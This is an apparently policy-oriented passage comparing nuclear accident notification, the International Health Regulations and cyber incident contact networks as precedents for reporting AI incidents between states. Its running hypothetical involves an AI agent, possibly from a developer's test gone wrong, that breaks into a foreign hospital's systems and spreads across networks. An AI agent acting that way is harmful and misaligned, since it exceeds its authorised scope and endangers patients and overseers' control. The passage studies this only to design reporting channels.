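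Under Article 7, every state names a point of contact that is available at all hours, and the IAEA maintains the list and a contact point of its own. Under Article 4, once the agency receives a notification, it must inform all the parties, its own member states and any other state that may be affected. Two governments that do not talk to each other directly can therefore still warn each other through the agency. However, the IAEA can pass on only what it receives, because the convention gives it no power to investigate an accident or correct a false report. States may also opt out of the provisions for taking disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, and the United States, the Soviet Union, China and France all did.

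Under Article 3, states "may" notify other accidents, including those involving nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers pledged to disclose a weapons accident if it seemed likely to affect a neighbouring country. In early October 1986, before the convention was in force, a Soviet nuclear submarine suffered an explosion in the Atlantic and sank. Blix told the United Nations that Moscow had "immediately notified" the IAEA, according to the UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Fifth Meeting* (1986). The notification was impressive because it was voluntary and concerned a military secret. But the submarine was in waters that the US Navy watched closely, so Dobrynin's argument that the Americans would notice anyway applied too.

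### The alarm and the scale today

More than 120 states have since joined the convention. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, which opened in 2005, receives notifications at any hour. National contact points post them in standard forms on a protected website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies, where their counterparts can read them and ask questions. Before passing a message on, the centre checks with the sender that it is authentic. This can confirm that the message came from the government concerned, but not that its contents are true.

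An event's rating on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale does not determine whether the convention applies. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the scale in 1990 to help governments explain events to the public. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Ratings depend on harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the facility, and the failure of safety layers. A near miss with no release can still be rated under the last criterion. The IAEA asks states to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours, but each state rates its own events.

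Engineers also exchange detailed accounts of faults through a reporting system for nuclear plants that predates Chernobyl. Keeping these routine reports separate from emergency notifications is sensible, because engineers can describe a faulty valve without implying that a neighbouring country is in danger, and states can send an emergency message before they have a full technical explanation.

### Fukushima, ruthenium and Nyonoksa

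On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The IAEA's seismic specialists alerted its emergency centre about an hour and a half after the earthquake, and Japanese authorities told the agency later that day that the plant was on heightened alert. Details followed more slowly, and within days Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general and a former Japanese diplomat, was publicly asking Japan for faster and fuller information. Japan rated the accident at level 4 on 12 March, level 5 on 18 March and level 7, the maximum, on 12 April.

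Much of the delay was probably due to ignorance, since the disaster had disabled most of the monitoring posts near the plant. But in April the operator deliberately discharged contaminated water into the sea, which it could have announced in good time. South Korea complained that it had received no proper warning, and Japan later accepted that its notice to neighbours had been inadequate. Stations run by the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban tracked the release across the northern hemisphere within about two weeks. The isotopes they detected pointed to badly damaged fuel well before the operator acknowledged the meltdowns in May.

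From the end of September 2017, laboratories across Europe detected airborne ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel, but nobody sent a notification. The IAEA asked governments for their readings, and none reported an accident that could explain them. In November the French radiation safety institute placed the probable source between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's weather service then confirmed very high readings near Mayak, a plant in the Urals that reprocesses spent fuel. Rosatom, the state company that owns the plant, denied any accident. Scientists from across Europe pooled more than 1,300 measurements and concluded in 2019 that Mayak was the likely source, a finding Russia has never accepted.

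Even if they are right, Russia may not have broken the convention. The concentrations that reached other countries were harmless, so Moscow could argue that the release had no safety significance abroad. The French institute estimated that a similar accident in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres of the site. The criterion the Netherlands proposed in 1986 might have covered such a case if the local authorities had taken those measures.

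On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five nuclear specialists. The defence ministry initially said a liquid-fuelled rocket engine had failed and radiation was normal, while officials in nearby Severodvinsk reported a brief rise. Two days later Rosatom said its staff had been working on an isotope power source. American officials believed the explosion involved a nuclear-powered cruise missile. There is no public record that Russia notified the IAEA or neighbouring states.

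Test-ban stations abroad detected the explosion from seismic and very low-frequency sound waves. Evidence of radiation was harder to get. Two Russian stations in the test-ban network stopped sending radiation data within days, and others followed. Moscow replied that sharing the data was voluntary. Norway detected a trace of radioactive iodine near the border but could not say whether it came from the explosion. The strongest evidence came from Russia's own weather service, which reported short-lived isotopes that suggest a reactor. If a reactor exploded, Article 1 arguably covered the facility, but the tiny amount of radiation abroad again gave Russia grounds to argue that it had no duty to notify.

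Monitoring can also detect releases that nobody explains and that may not matter. In June 2020 Nordic authorities found small amounts of radioactive cobalt, ruthenium and caesium, and a test-ban station in Stockholm recorded raised levels, according to The Nomad Today. Charter 97's *Radioactive Substances Have Been Found In The Air In Finland* describes similar traces from January 2026, again with no known source.

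The convention has therefore worked best when the state responsible for reporting had little to hide or little chance of hiding it. Japan gave notice, although late on some points. Outside evidence made Russia's silence over the ruthenium embarrassing but did not end it.

### What an AI agreement could borrow

The speed with which governments agreed the 1986 convention supports the case for drafting AI rules before a serious accident. The convention is a closer precedent than the refrigerant amendment that the Chatham House paper cites. The 1984 guidelines failed as guidelines, but they gave the drafters a text to work from once governments were willing to be bound. An accident does not make governments willing to accept every obligation, however. After Chernobyl, they accepted a duty to notify but left inspection and compensation for later.

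The two-part message should transfer easily to AI incidents. The first notice could give the time, the kind of event and the system involved. The second could add the suspected cause, the affected networks, the steps taken to contain the system and where it might spread next. The last item would serve the same purpose as the weather forecast in Article 5. In the hospital case, B's officials could act on this message even if A did not yet know the cause. Relaying the message through an international office would help if the two governments had stopped talking.

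The convention's trigger for notification is a poor model for AI incidents. Radiation has agreed units of measurement, and a cloud reaches some countries before others, so officials can at least estimate who is at risk. AI harms range from stolen records to failed hospital equipment and have no common unit. An agent can also enter networks in many countries before its developer notices. If a state had to judge how serious an incident was for other states before warning them, it would probably send the warning later and have an easy excuse for not sending it at all.

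The largest difference between nuclear accidents and AI incidents is how well outsiders can detect them. Swedish scientists used one air filter and a set of wind tracks to show that a foreign reactor had failed. The victim of an AI agent may see an intrusion just as clearly, but nothing in the traffic identifies the developer as reliably as isotope ratios identify a reactor. At best, the victim is like the Europeans in 2017, who had good evidence of the event and a suspect who denied it. If the failure stays inside a company's systems, other countries may have nothing to measure, and Dobrynin's reason for disclosure would no longer apply.

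## The International Health Regulations and outbreak reporting

A new disease can give foreign governments even less warning than a reactor accident. Instruments abroad cannot detect it before an infected traveller arrives, and for the first weeks the only evidence may be a few patients in one city's hospitals. The World Health Organization (WHO) administers the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries and contain the most detailed multilateral rules for reporting such events quickly. The regulations go further than the nuclear convention by setting deadlines in hours and letting the WHO act on information that the government concerned did not supply.

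### SARS

Governments have bargained over outbreak reports since 1851, when they held the first international sanitary conference to deal with cholera. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes the two principles that emerged: states tell each other about disease, and in return they limit the damage their health measures do to trade. By 2002 the duty to report covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When an unfamiliar pneumonia appeared in southern China that November, the Regulations did not require China to report it.

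WHO still heard about the outbreak through a Canadian-run system that scans online news, which picked up signs of influenza on 27 November, according to Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*. China dismissed WHO's request for details, and WHO had no authority to alert other countries without Chinese consent. WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, after reports in the Hong Kong media. The next day Beijing reported 300 cases and five deaths, and it later dated the start of the outbreak to 16 November. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* reports that an infected physician travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong later in February and passed the virus to residents and international travellers. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy an estimated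 $30–100 billion.

The Chinese government continued to conceal cases after the alert. In April Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, told journalists that Beijing's military hospitals had far more SARS patients than the government admitted. On 20 April the government raised the city's count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor.

Governments had been revising the Regulations since 1995 without much urgency. After SARS they finished within about two years, and the new text took effect in June 2007. Ge reports that governments agreed early on about the duty to report, but disagreed about WHO's authority to release information because they feared the economic consequences. They accepted that authority on condition that WHO consult the country concerned first. The Regulations bind every WHO member that does not opt out by a deadline, which is one reason almost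 every country is a party.

### From a hospital ward to Geneva

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives the full rules, with the latest changes marked. Local health workers must pass essential information upwards "immediately". National authorities must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. If the event is notifiable, the country's National Focal Point, an office WHO can reach at all times, must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It then keeps sending whatever information the country has about laboratory results, the source, cases and deaths, and control measures.

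The weak point is the period before the 48 hours begin, because the regulations set no limit in hours for getting a report from a hospital ward to the national government. Ministers can also get involved later, before a country notifies WHO. According to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the British office seeks the health ministry's approval before notifying WHO of a disease on the mandatory list, though it still undertakes to notify WHO within 24 hours of confirming the case.

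That list has four entries: smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. One case is enough. The list spares officials an argument about severity, and proposals for AI have borrowed the idea. Cholera, Ebola, yellow fever and several other diseases must go through a decision instrument, as must any other event of potential international concern, whatever its cause. The instrument asks four questions:

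1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A state must notify WHO if two of the answers are "yes." The scope is wide in practice. By the end of 2011, WHO had posted 24 U.S. events on a secure website. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* lists an oil spill and contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, among them.

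On 31 December 2019, Wuhan's health officials announced that they had found 27 people with pneumonia of unknown cause. Seven were severely ill, and several had links to one food market in the city of 11 million. The answer to the instrument's first question could be "yes" because the attached guidance requires only the potential for high impact, and counts a dense population towards it. The second answer was also "yes" because the guidance lists an unknown agent as an example of an unusual event. Those two answers were enough to require China to notify WHO. The fourth answer was "yes" too, since SARS had led to travel restrictions. The third was still uncertain because nobody had yet shown that the disease spread between people.

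Under the fourth question, likely restrictions are a reason to report, so the duty is clearest when a government has the most to lose by reporting.

WHO may act on reports from the press, doctors or laboratories without waiting for a government to notify it. Other states should also tell WHO within 24 hours if they find evidence of imported or exported cases. WHO must then ask the government concerned for verification, and the government has 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever information is available. The Regulations define verification only as the state's own confirmation of events on its territory. WHO's experts can visit only if the state agrees. If the state declines to cooperate and the risk is large enough, WHO can share what it knows with other governments.

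Confidentiality depends on where the information came from and how serious the event is. WHO generally does not share a state's own notification with other governments until it has confirmed international spread, declared an emergency, or found evidence that the country cannot contain the disease or that travel and trade need immediate controls. This gives a government some protection if it reports an event that turns out to be minor. WHO may release information to the public once other information about the event is already public.

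| Design choice | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|
| Trigger | One case of four listed diseases, or two "yes" answers to four questions |
| Deadline | 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify; 24 to answer a query from WHO |
| Content | Available facts first, then continuing updates |
| Recipient | WHO, through a National Focal Point reachable at all times |
| Confidentiality | WHO holds a state's notification back until the event meets set conditions |
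| What follows | Offers of help and non-binding recommendations; no penalty for silence, no compensation for reporting |

### Wuhan

The dates below come mainly from WHO's published timeline of its response to COVID-19.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A hospital doctor in Wuhan reports unusual pneumonia cases to local health officials |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals an internal notice, which leaks online |
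| 31 December | The commission publishes a statement, and WHO's office in China finds it on the website |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| 3 January | China gives WHO information on 44 cases |
| 5 January | WHO informs all states and publishes a notice |
| 11 January | A Shanghai laboratory's genome sequence of the virus appears online |
| 12 January | China officially shares the sequence |
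| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee meets and cannot agree; Wuhan locks down |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency |

On speed alone, the system did fairly well, especially compared with the three months of silence over SARS. WHO learned of the outbreak from a public source on the day that source appeared. China's reply of 3 January missed the 24-hour limit for answering a query. But if national officials first heard of the cluster on 30 or 31 December, the reply came close to the 72 hours that the Regulations allow for assessment and notification together.

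The content of the reports was much worse than their timing. On 3 January China's National Health Commission ordered laboratories not to publish findings on the virus and to hand over or destroy their samples. The Associated Press later reported that three government laboratories had decoded the genome more than a week before China released it. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finished its sequence on 5 January, and an Australian colleague posted it on 11 January without official permission. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification". Laboratories abroad needed the sequence to design reliable tests, so the unauthorized release may have helped them more than the official notification did.

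An even earlier chance came on 28 December, when a scientist in Beijing submitted a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, a public database run by the American government. GenBank's staff asked for missing technical details, got no answer, and never published the sequence. The submission became public only in January 2024, through a congressional inquiry. It could go unnoticed without anyone hiding it, because GenBank's staff were checking whether the paperwork was complete and had no reason to treat the submission as a warning.

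Chinese officials also said until mid-January that they had no clear evidence of spread between people. WHO had the legal power to contradict them but little information of its own, and it needed Chinese consent to send experts. WHO publicly praised Beijing, but in recordings obtained by the Associated Press, its officials complained privately that China was giving them too little information. An independent panel set up at the request of WHO's members concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one. An international office for AI incidents would be in much the same position if all its information came from the developer or the developer's government.

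### Why reports come late

Governments have become faster at discovering outbreaks, but it is less clear that they have become faster at announcing them. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) measured the delays in 347 outbreaks that WHO had published. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 20 days to its discovery, 32 days to the first public announcement and 49 days to WHO's report. The delay in discovery fell by an average of 5.5% a year and the delay in public communication by 2.5%.

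Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after the Regulations took effect in June 2007. Discovery was significantly faster afterwards, but the change in communication was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the faster discovery may owe little to the legal duty, because when the researchers tried other cut-off years, the largest gain came at 2005, two years before the Regulations took effect. SARS or the spread of the internet could explain that. Governments may also have changed their behaviour once they had agreed on the rules. Ge notes, for example, that East Asian states were reporting human cases of bird flu before they were legally obliged to.

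Secrecy, as well as limited capacity, may delay outbreak reports. In the least democratic quarter of countries, the median outbreak was discovered after 10 days but reached the public only after 32.5. In the most democratic quarter, the figures were 17 and 23. This contrast is weak evidence, because Kluberg and colleagues found no clear trend across all four groups. Their sample also excludes any outbreak that a government hid successfully. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* found an association between reporting delays and civil liberties, and *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* found one with press freedom. But free countries differ from others in many ways that could also speed up reports.

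*Concealing Disease* uses data on the timeliness of outbreak reports from 1996 to 2014 and concludes that unwillingness, not just inability, delays them. Inability is still common. Field epidemiologists in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* described shortages of staff and diagnostic equipment alongside political and bureaucratic obstacles. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* examined Thailand, which recorded 1,435 events in 2024 and the first half of 2025. Officials met the target of notifying domestic health authorities within a day in 73% of the cases with usable data. The rate was 90% for diseases already classed as dangerous but only 60% for respiratory infections, and a new virus like SARS would probably look like an ordinary respiratory infection at first.

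### The price of reporting

The best evidence that incentives affect whether governments report outbreaks comes from meningitis. After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia made vaccination compulsory for pilgrims. A country that reported cases now risked closer scrutiny of its travellers. In 1996 WHO helped set up a scheme that supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show their cases had passed an epidemic threshold. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines reports from 54 African countries across both changes. Under the Saudi rules, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting cases each year. After the vaccine scheme began, 6.2% more reported each year.

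The fall was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries that often have large outbreaks, because governments outside the belt could plausibly claim to have no cases. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar swings. The evidence for the reward is stronger than the evidence for the penalty, because the effect of the Saudi rules is only weakly significant when measles trends are the comparison. WHO also standardised meningitis reporting when the scheme began, which may account for some of the increase. Even so, the pattern suggests that a government with an AI incident might report it sooner if reporting brought technical help with containment.

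Ge used 2,874 WHO outbreak reports to test whether WHO's power to publish without consent changed behaviour. Before the reform, a government on poor terms with rich countries could expect bans and little aid if it reported an outbreak, so it had reason to stay silent. Silence protected it less once WHO could publish anyway. As expected, reports from states politically distant from the United States rose after 2005 relative to reports from closer ones. States distant from China or Russia showed no such increase. The direction of the result is fairly consistent, but its size varies about sevenfold across Ge's eight specifications, and it is not statistically significant in one of them. The number of reports is also an imperfect measure of how open governments are, since severe outbreaks generate more reports, although Ge tries to correct for this.

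When a country reports an outbreak, other governments regularly restrict trade or travel with it, against WHO's advice. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, 47 states imposed barriers that WHO had recommended against. Worsnop (2016) argues in *Domestic politics and the WHO’s International Health Regulations* that governments used these barriers to protect themselves politically at home. *Provoking Barriers* finds that close to a quarter of states imposed barriers both then and during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, and suggests that WHO's declaration of an emergency may encourage them. Private decisions add to the economic damage. Hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during SARS, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*.

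South Africa's experience with the Omicron variant of COVID-19 shows how quickly a penalty can follow a report. The country reported the variant to WHO on 24 November 2021, and its scientists announced it publicly the next day. That evening Britain said it would suspend flights from six southern African countries from noon on 26 November. The European Union and the United States announced restrictions on the 26th. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. The United States kept its ban until 31 December, when Omicron was already spreading widely there.

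Early border restrictions can slow a disease, so the governments that imposed them may have had sound public health reasons. The Regulations allow governments to go beyond WHO's advice if they give a public health justification, but nobody can force them to lift a measure or compensate the country it hurts. South Africa's conduct also complicates the argument that penalties discourage countries from reporting outbreaks. It lost flights after announcing the Beta variant, yet it reported Omicron promptly a year later. Its scientists worked in public and shared sequences with colleagues abroad, so the government would have found it difficult to conceal the variant even if it had wanted to.

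### Samples in exchange for vaccines

The Regulations require countries to share information but do not expressly require them to hand over virus samples, which vaccine makers may need. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending samples to WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia's health minister argued that poor countries were giving away viruses and would then be unable to afford the vaccines. Many governments thought the refusal reckless because it made a pandemic harder to spot, but it gave Indonesia leverage over richer countries that needed the samples.

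WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share samples of influenza viruses with pandemic potential through WHO's laboratory network. Manufacturers that use the network help pay for it, and those that receive samples sign contracts with WHO. A vaccine maker can promise, for example, to donate at least 10% of its production in a pandemic or to reserve that share at affordable prices. The framework has two large gaps. It covers only influenza, and its contracts apply to physical samples, which a company may not need if it can make a vaccine from a downloaded sequence.

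The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would extend the exchange to other pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce available to WHO, donating at least half of that share. Negotiators left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing and have been unable to agree on it. Governments cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is complete, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, a reprint of a May 2026 WHO statement.

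Much of the disagreement concerns who can see the data and on what terms. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries would find it hard to claim a share of a resulting vaccine if nobody knew which company had downloaded the sequence. In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing basic questions, including which pathogens the annex should cover, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from an advocacy network that supports developing countries. In November, WHO's members reaffirmed their aim of finishing the annex in time for their annual assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

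Tying data to benefits gives poor countries a reason to share, but it slows the agreement. The nuclear convention, which left compensation out, took five months. The pathogen exchange is still not in force more than six years after the Wuhan outbreak.

### The 2024 amendments and the American withdrawal

Governments amended the Regulations in June 2024, in fairly direct response to the Wuhan outbreak. The decision instrument now lists clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause among the events that officials must assess. WHO now "should", rather than "may", share information about a serious risk when a government refuses to cooperate. A new, higher alert, the pandemic emergency, covers diseases that threaten to overwhelm health systems in several countries. The amendments also provide for funding, which the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*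 says supporters had long sought for poorer countries. The amendments give WHO no right to inspect and create no penalty for concealing outbreaks or imposing unjustified travel bans.

The amended text took effect on 19 September 2025 and applies to 182 of the 196 parties, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, arguing that they were vague and threatened American sovereignty over health policy. The text gives limited support to the sovereignty objection, because it defines WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice". The duties to report and to build up health systems are binding, but most date from 2005.

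The United States was also leaving WHO. President Donald Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, citing the organisation's handling of COVID-19 and its failure to show independence from its members. The United States declared the process complete on 22 January 2026. WHO lost its largest funder partly because China had withheld information from it. It is unclear whether the United States still has duties under the 2005 text. Article 64 allows a country outside WHO to join the Regulations by giving notice, but it does not cover a member that leaves.

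Ge's results suggest that the United States is giving up a system that served it well, since the states that reported more after the reform were those least friendly to Washington. It has turned instead to bilateral agreements, signing a health agreement with Kenya in December 2025, the first of several with African governments, that combines aid with access to health data. According to drafts reported in the press, the United States also sought prompt access to partner countries' samples of dangerous pathogens. Paying for access directly may get samples to American laboratories faster than the annex will. But an agreement between two governments does not oblige either to warn a third, so Kenya's neighbours still depend on the Regulations for warnings.

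## Contact networks for cyber incidents

Warnings about computer attacks travel over several overlapping networks, whereas disease reports go to the World Health Organization, which passes them on. No global treaty obliges a government to warn a rival about an attack coming from its own territory. These networks are still the closest thing to an existing channel for AI incidents, because an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers looks at first like any other intruder, and the hospital will call its usual cyber incident responders.

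### Response teams

A computer emergency response team (CERT) helps organisations contain an attack and recover from it. Carnegie Mellon University opened the first one in 1988, weeks after a self-copying program overloaded thousands of computers on the early internet. Most countries now have a national team, and many large companies have their own.

The teams mostly exchange technical indicators, which are traces an intruder leaves behind, such as the network addresses of the attacking servers, the internet domains they contact and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. In the hospital case, B's national team would send A's team the addresses and the times of the connections. A's team could ask the hosting company to cut the server off and find out who had rented it, while other hospitals searched their own records for the same traces. The teams can do this without first settling who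 was responsible, which makes it easier to ask a rival for help. But B might learn only that the server had stopped sending traffic, not whether someone had used it for spying, theft or a test that went wrong.

Senders use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels, to limit how widely a message is shared. Red material is only for the people in the exchange, amber for the recipient's organisation and its clients, green for the wider security community, and clear for anyone. The labels have no legal force, but a team that ignores them loses the trust of its peers. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST, maintains the protocol and published examples of its use in 2026.

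FIRST dates from 1990 and is the main global association of incident response teams. Existing members must sponsor new ones. It offers a directory, mailing lists, training and conferences, so that people who may need each other's help at short notice have already met, but it does not run a control room. Membership passed 820 teams during 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026), and SecurityBrief UK later put it at more than 837 teams in 115 countries. Chris Gibson, who runs FIRST, says that the organisations that recover fastest already have trusted networks in place. The claim is plausible, though he made it while promoting FIRST's conferences.

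Technical networks can also include people whose governments barely speak. APCERT, the Asia-Pacific association, has long had teams from both China and Taiwan. But trust is limited because many national teams belong to security services. Britain's is part of its signals intelligence agency, and Russia's national centre for computer incidents answers to the FSB, the domestic security service. A victim that tells such a team how it detected an intrusion may be helping the people who ordered the intrusion.

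### Police contacts

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which governments signed in Budapest in 2001, has about 80 parties. Article 35 requires each of them to keep a contact point available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. An investigator in one country can ask the contact point in another to preserve data before a company deletes it, give technical advice or help find a suspect. The duty to assist is binding, but neither Russia nor China has joined the convention.

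The network also exists for investigating crimes, and the convention's main offences require intent. On the first morning, B's police could reasonably treat the hospital break-in as a crime and ask A for the server's records. But if A's developer had lost control of a test, A would have no obvious reason to warn B through a police network.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which began as a Russian initiative, would create a similar 24/7 network that includes more of the rival states. Russia, China and the European Union were among the 72 signatories when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign there. It takes effect only after 40 ratifications. Its network may also provide electronic data to avert an emergency, which could include an AI agent still moving through hospital systems. Human rights groups and technology companies fear that governments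 will use the treaty's broad powers against dissidents and security researchers. If they are right, contact points will have to check a rival's urgent request carefully before answering it.

### Diplomats and the UN directory

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. In 2013 and 2016 they adopted 16 voluntary measures to keep cyber incidents from causing conflict. States nominate contact points, update the details every year and report changes within 30 days. They may also ask each other for consultations if an incident could cause political or military tension.

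Regional lists like this one were the model for the UN's Global Points of Contact Directory. While governments were designing the directory, the UN's disarmament research institute studied the regional lists and found that contact details go out of date unless the secretariat keeps asking for new ones (UNIDIR, 2023). A few secretariats also ran "ping" tests, which measure how long a contact takes to answer a test message.

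The UN opened its global directory of points of contact on 9 May 2024 with 92 states, just under half its members, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). More than 110 had joined by 2025. The UN planned the first ping, a test of whether contacts respond, for June 2024. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* reported that most states took part in the ping. A simulation exercise was to follow in early 2025.

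Each state can nominate a diplomatic contact and a technical one. A diplomat in B could ask a counterpart in A whether A knows about the hospital attack, while the technical offices compare indicators. UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025) describes the directory's aim as secure and direct communication about incidents, including those affecting critical infrastructure. States have also drafted an optional message template.

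A does not have to answer. The closest thing to a rule is guidance in a 2021 report by government experts from 25 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Under this guidance, a victim should notify the state from which an attack seems to come, and that state should acknowledge the message and make reasonable efforts to help. Acknowledging the message does not mean accepting the victim's account, so a government can reply within the hour without admitting anything. But the guidance is voluntary, and it covers only a victim's complaint, so it does not require A to tell B about an incident that B has not discovered.

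| Design choice | FIRST and national teams | Budapest 24/7 network | UN directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 837 teams in 115 countries | About 80 parties | 92 states at launch, more than 110 by 2025 |
| Trigger | The team's own judgement | A criminal investigation or a need for electronic evidence | The state's own judgement |
| Deadline | None | Immediate help, with no number of hours | None |
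| Content | Technical indicators | The offence and the data to preserve | Free text or a voluntary template |
| Recipient | Another response team | An office reachable at all hours | Diplomatic or technical contact |
| Confidentiality | Colour labels | The requesting state may ask for secrecy | Restricted online portal |
| What follows | Voluntary help | Often a formal legal request | Voluntary acknowledgement and help |

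### A permanent home

The working group that created the directory finished in 2025. Its successor is a permanent UN forum, usually called the Global Mechanism. It held its opening session under Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the first full session for July 2026 and working-level meetings for 7–11 December. The directory can now develop without governments having to renew its parent body every few years. But EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* warns that the political divisions of the past two decades carry over into the forum.

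Those divisions affect how much states want from the directory. In July Russia called for improvements to it, legally binding agreements on information security and cyber exercises under UN auspices, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) described the directory as a voluntary tool for states that lack other contacts, and said it should not replace existing ones. Both positions fit the interests behind them, since European governments already have close contacts with friendly states, while Russia has lost many of its own contacts and would be hard to exclude from a UN list.

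Smaller states raised the practical problem of staffing. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, an automatic transcript of the debate, Vanuatu's delegate points out that the same few officials have to staff the UN directory, the police network, the regional arrangements and the links between response teams. The delegate asks for clear guidance on which channel serves which purpose. The same officials would have to staff any extra AI channel. Ireland asks states to use the directory in good faith, presumably because a government can also send a query to build a public case against the recipient.

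### FIRST's suspensions

In 2019 FIRST suspended Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, after the United States tightened its export rules. FIRST is an American non-profit corporation, so it has to obey US export law. CFR's *Cyber Week in Review* (2019) explains that it was unclear whether information shared among members counted as a restricted technology export. FIRST did not want to suspend Huawei. Gibson said that incident responders should work to limit the effect of sanctions on their community, and that companies such as Huawei should be able to take part, according to FierceTelecom's *Huawei has been temporarily suspended from membership*.

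The suspension was supposed to be temporary. But TF-CSIRT, a European association of response teams, lists Huawei's security team as having been outside FIRST since 2 September 2019. The entry, last changed in November 2025, also lists Huawei as a full member of a network of African and Islamic countries since January 2021. Huawei therefore kept some contacts, but in a different community from the one most Western teams belong to.

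FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, protested in *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2022) that the decision hurt the whole community by calling trust into question, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Members could reasonably worry that warnings they shared with Russian teams would reach Russian military hackers during a war. But malicious software can spread to both sides of a war. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017, spread worldwide and also hit Russian companies.

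FIRST's working relationships make sharing fast, but the suspensions showed that sanctions and war can remove a rival from it within weeks. It is much harder to exclude a state from the UN or the OSCE, partly because membership requires so little.

### The cyber hotlines of 2013 and 2015

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three communication links on cybersecurity. The two countries' response teams would exchange technical information, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry urgent questions about incidents, and a telephone line would connect senior officials in the White House and Russia's Security Council. A joint working group was meant to meet regularly, but the United States suspended it after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

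The line between the centres stayed open. On 31 October 2016, according to American press reports, the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election a week later. By then, stolen Democratic Party emails had been public for months. The message got through, but the dispute was over conduct that Washington believed Moscow had ordered, and each side had already formed its own view of what had happened. Moscow later proposed publishing the correspondence and said that Washington had refused.

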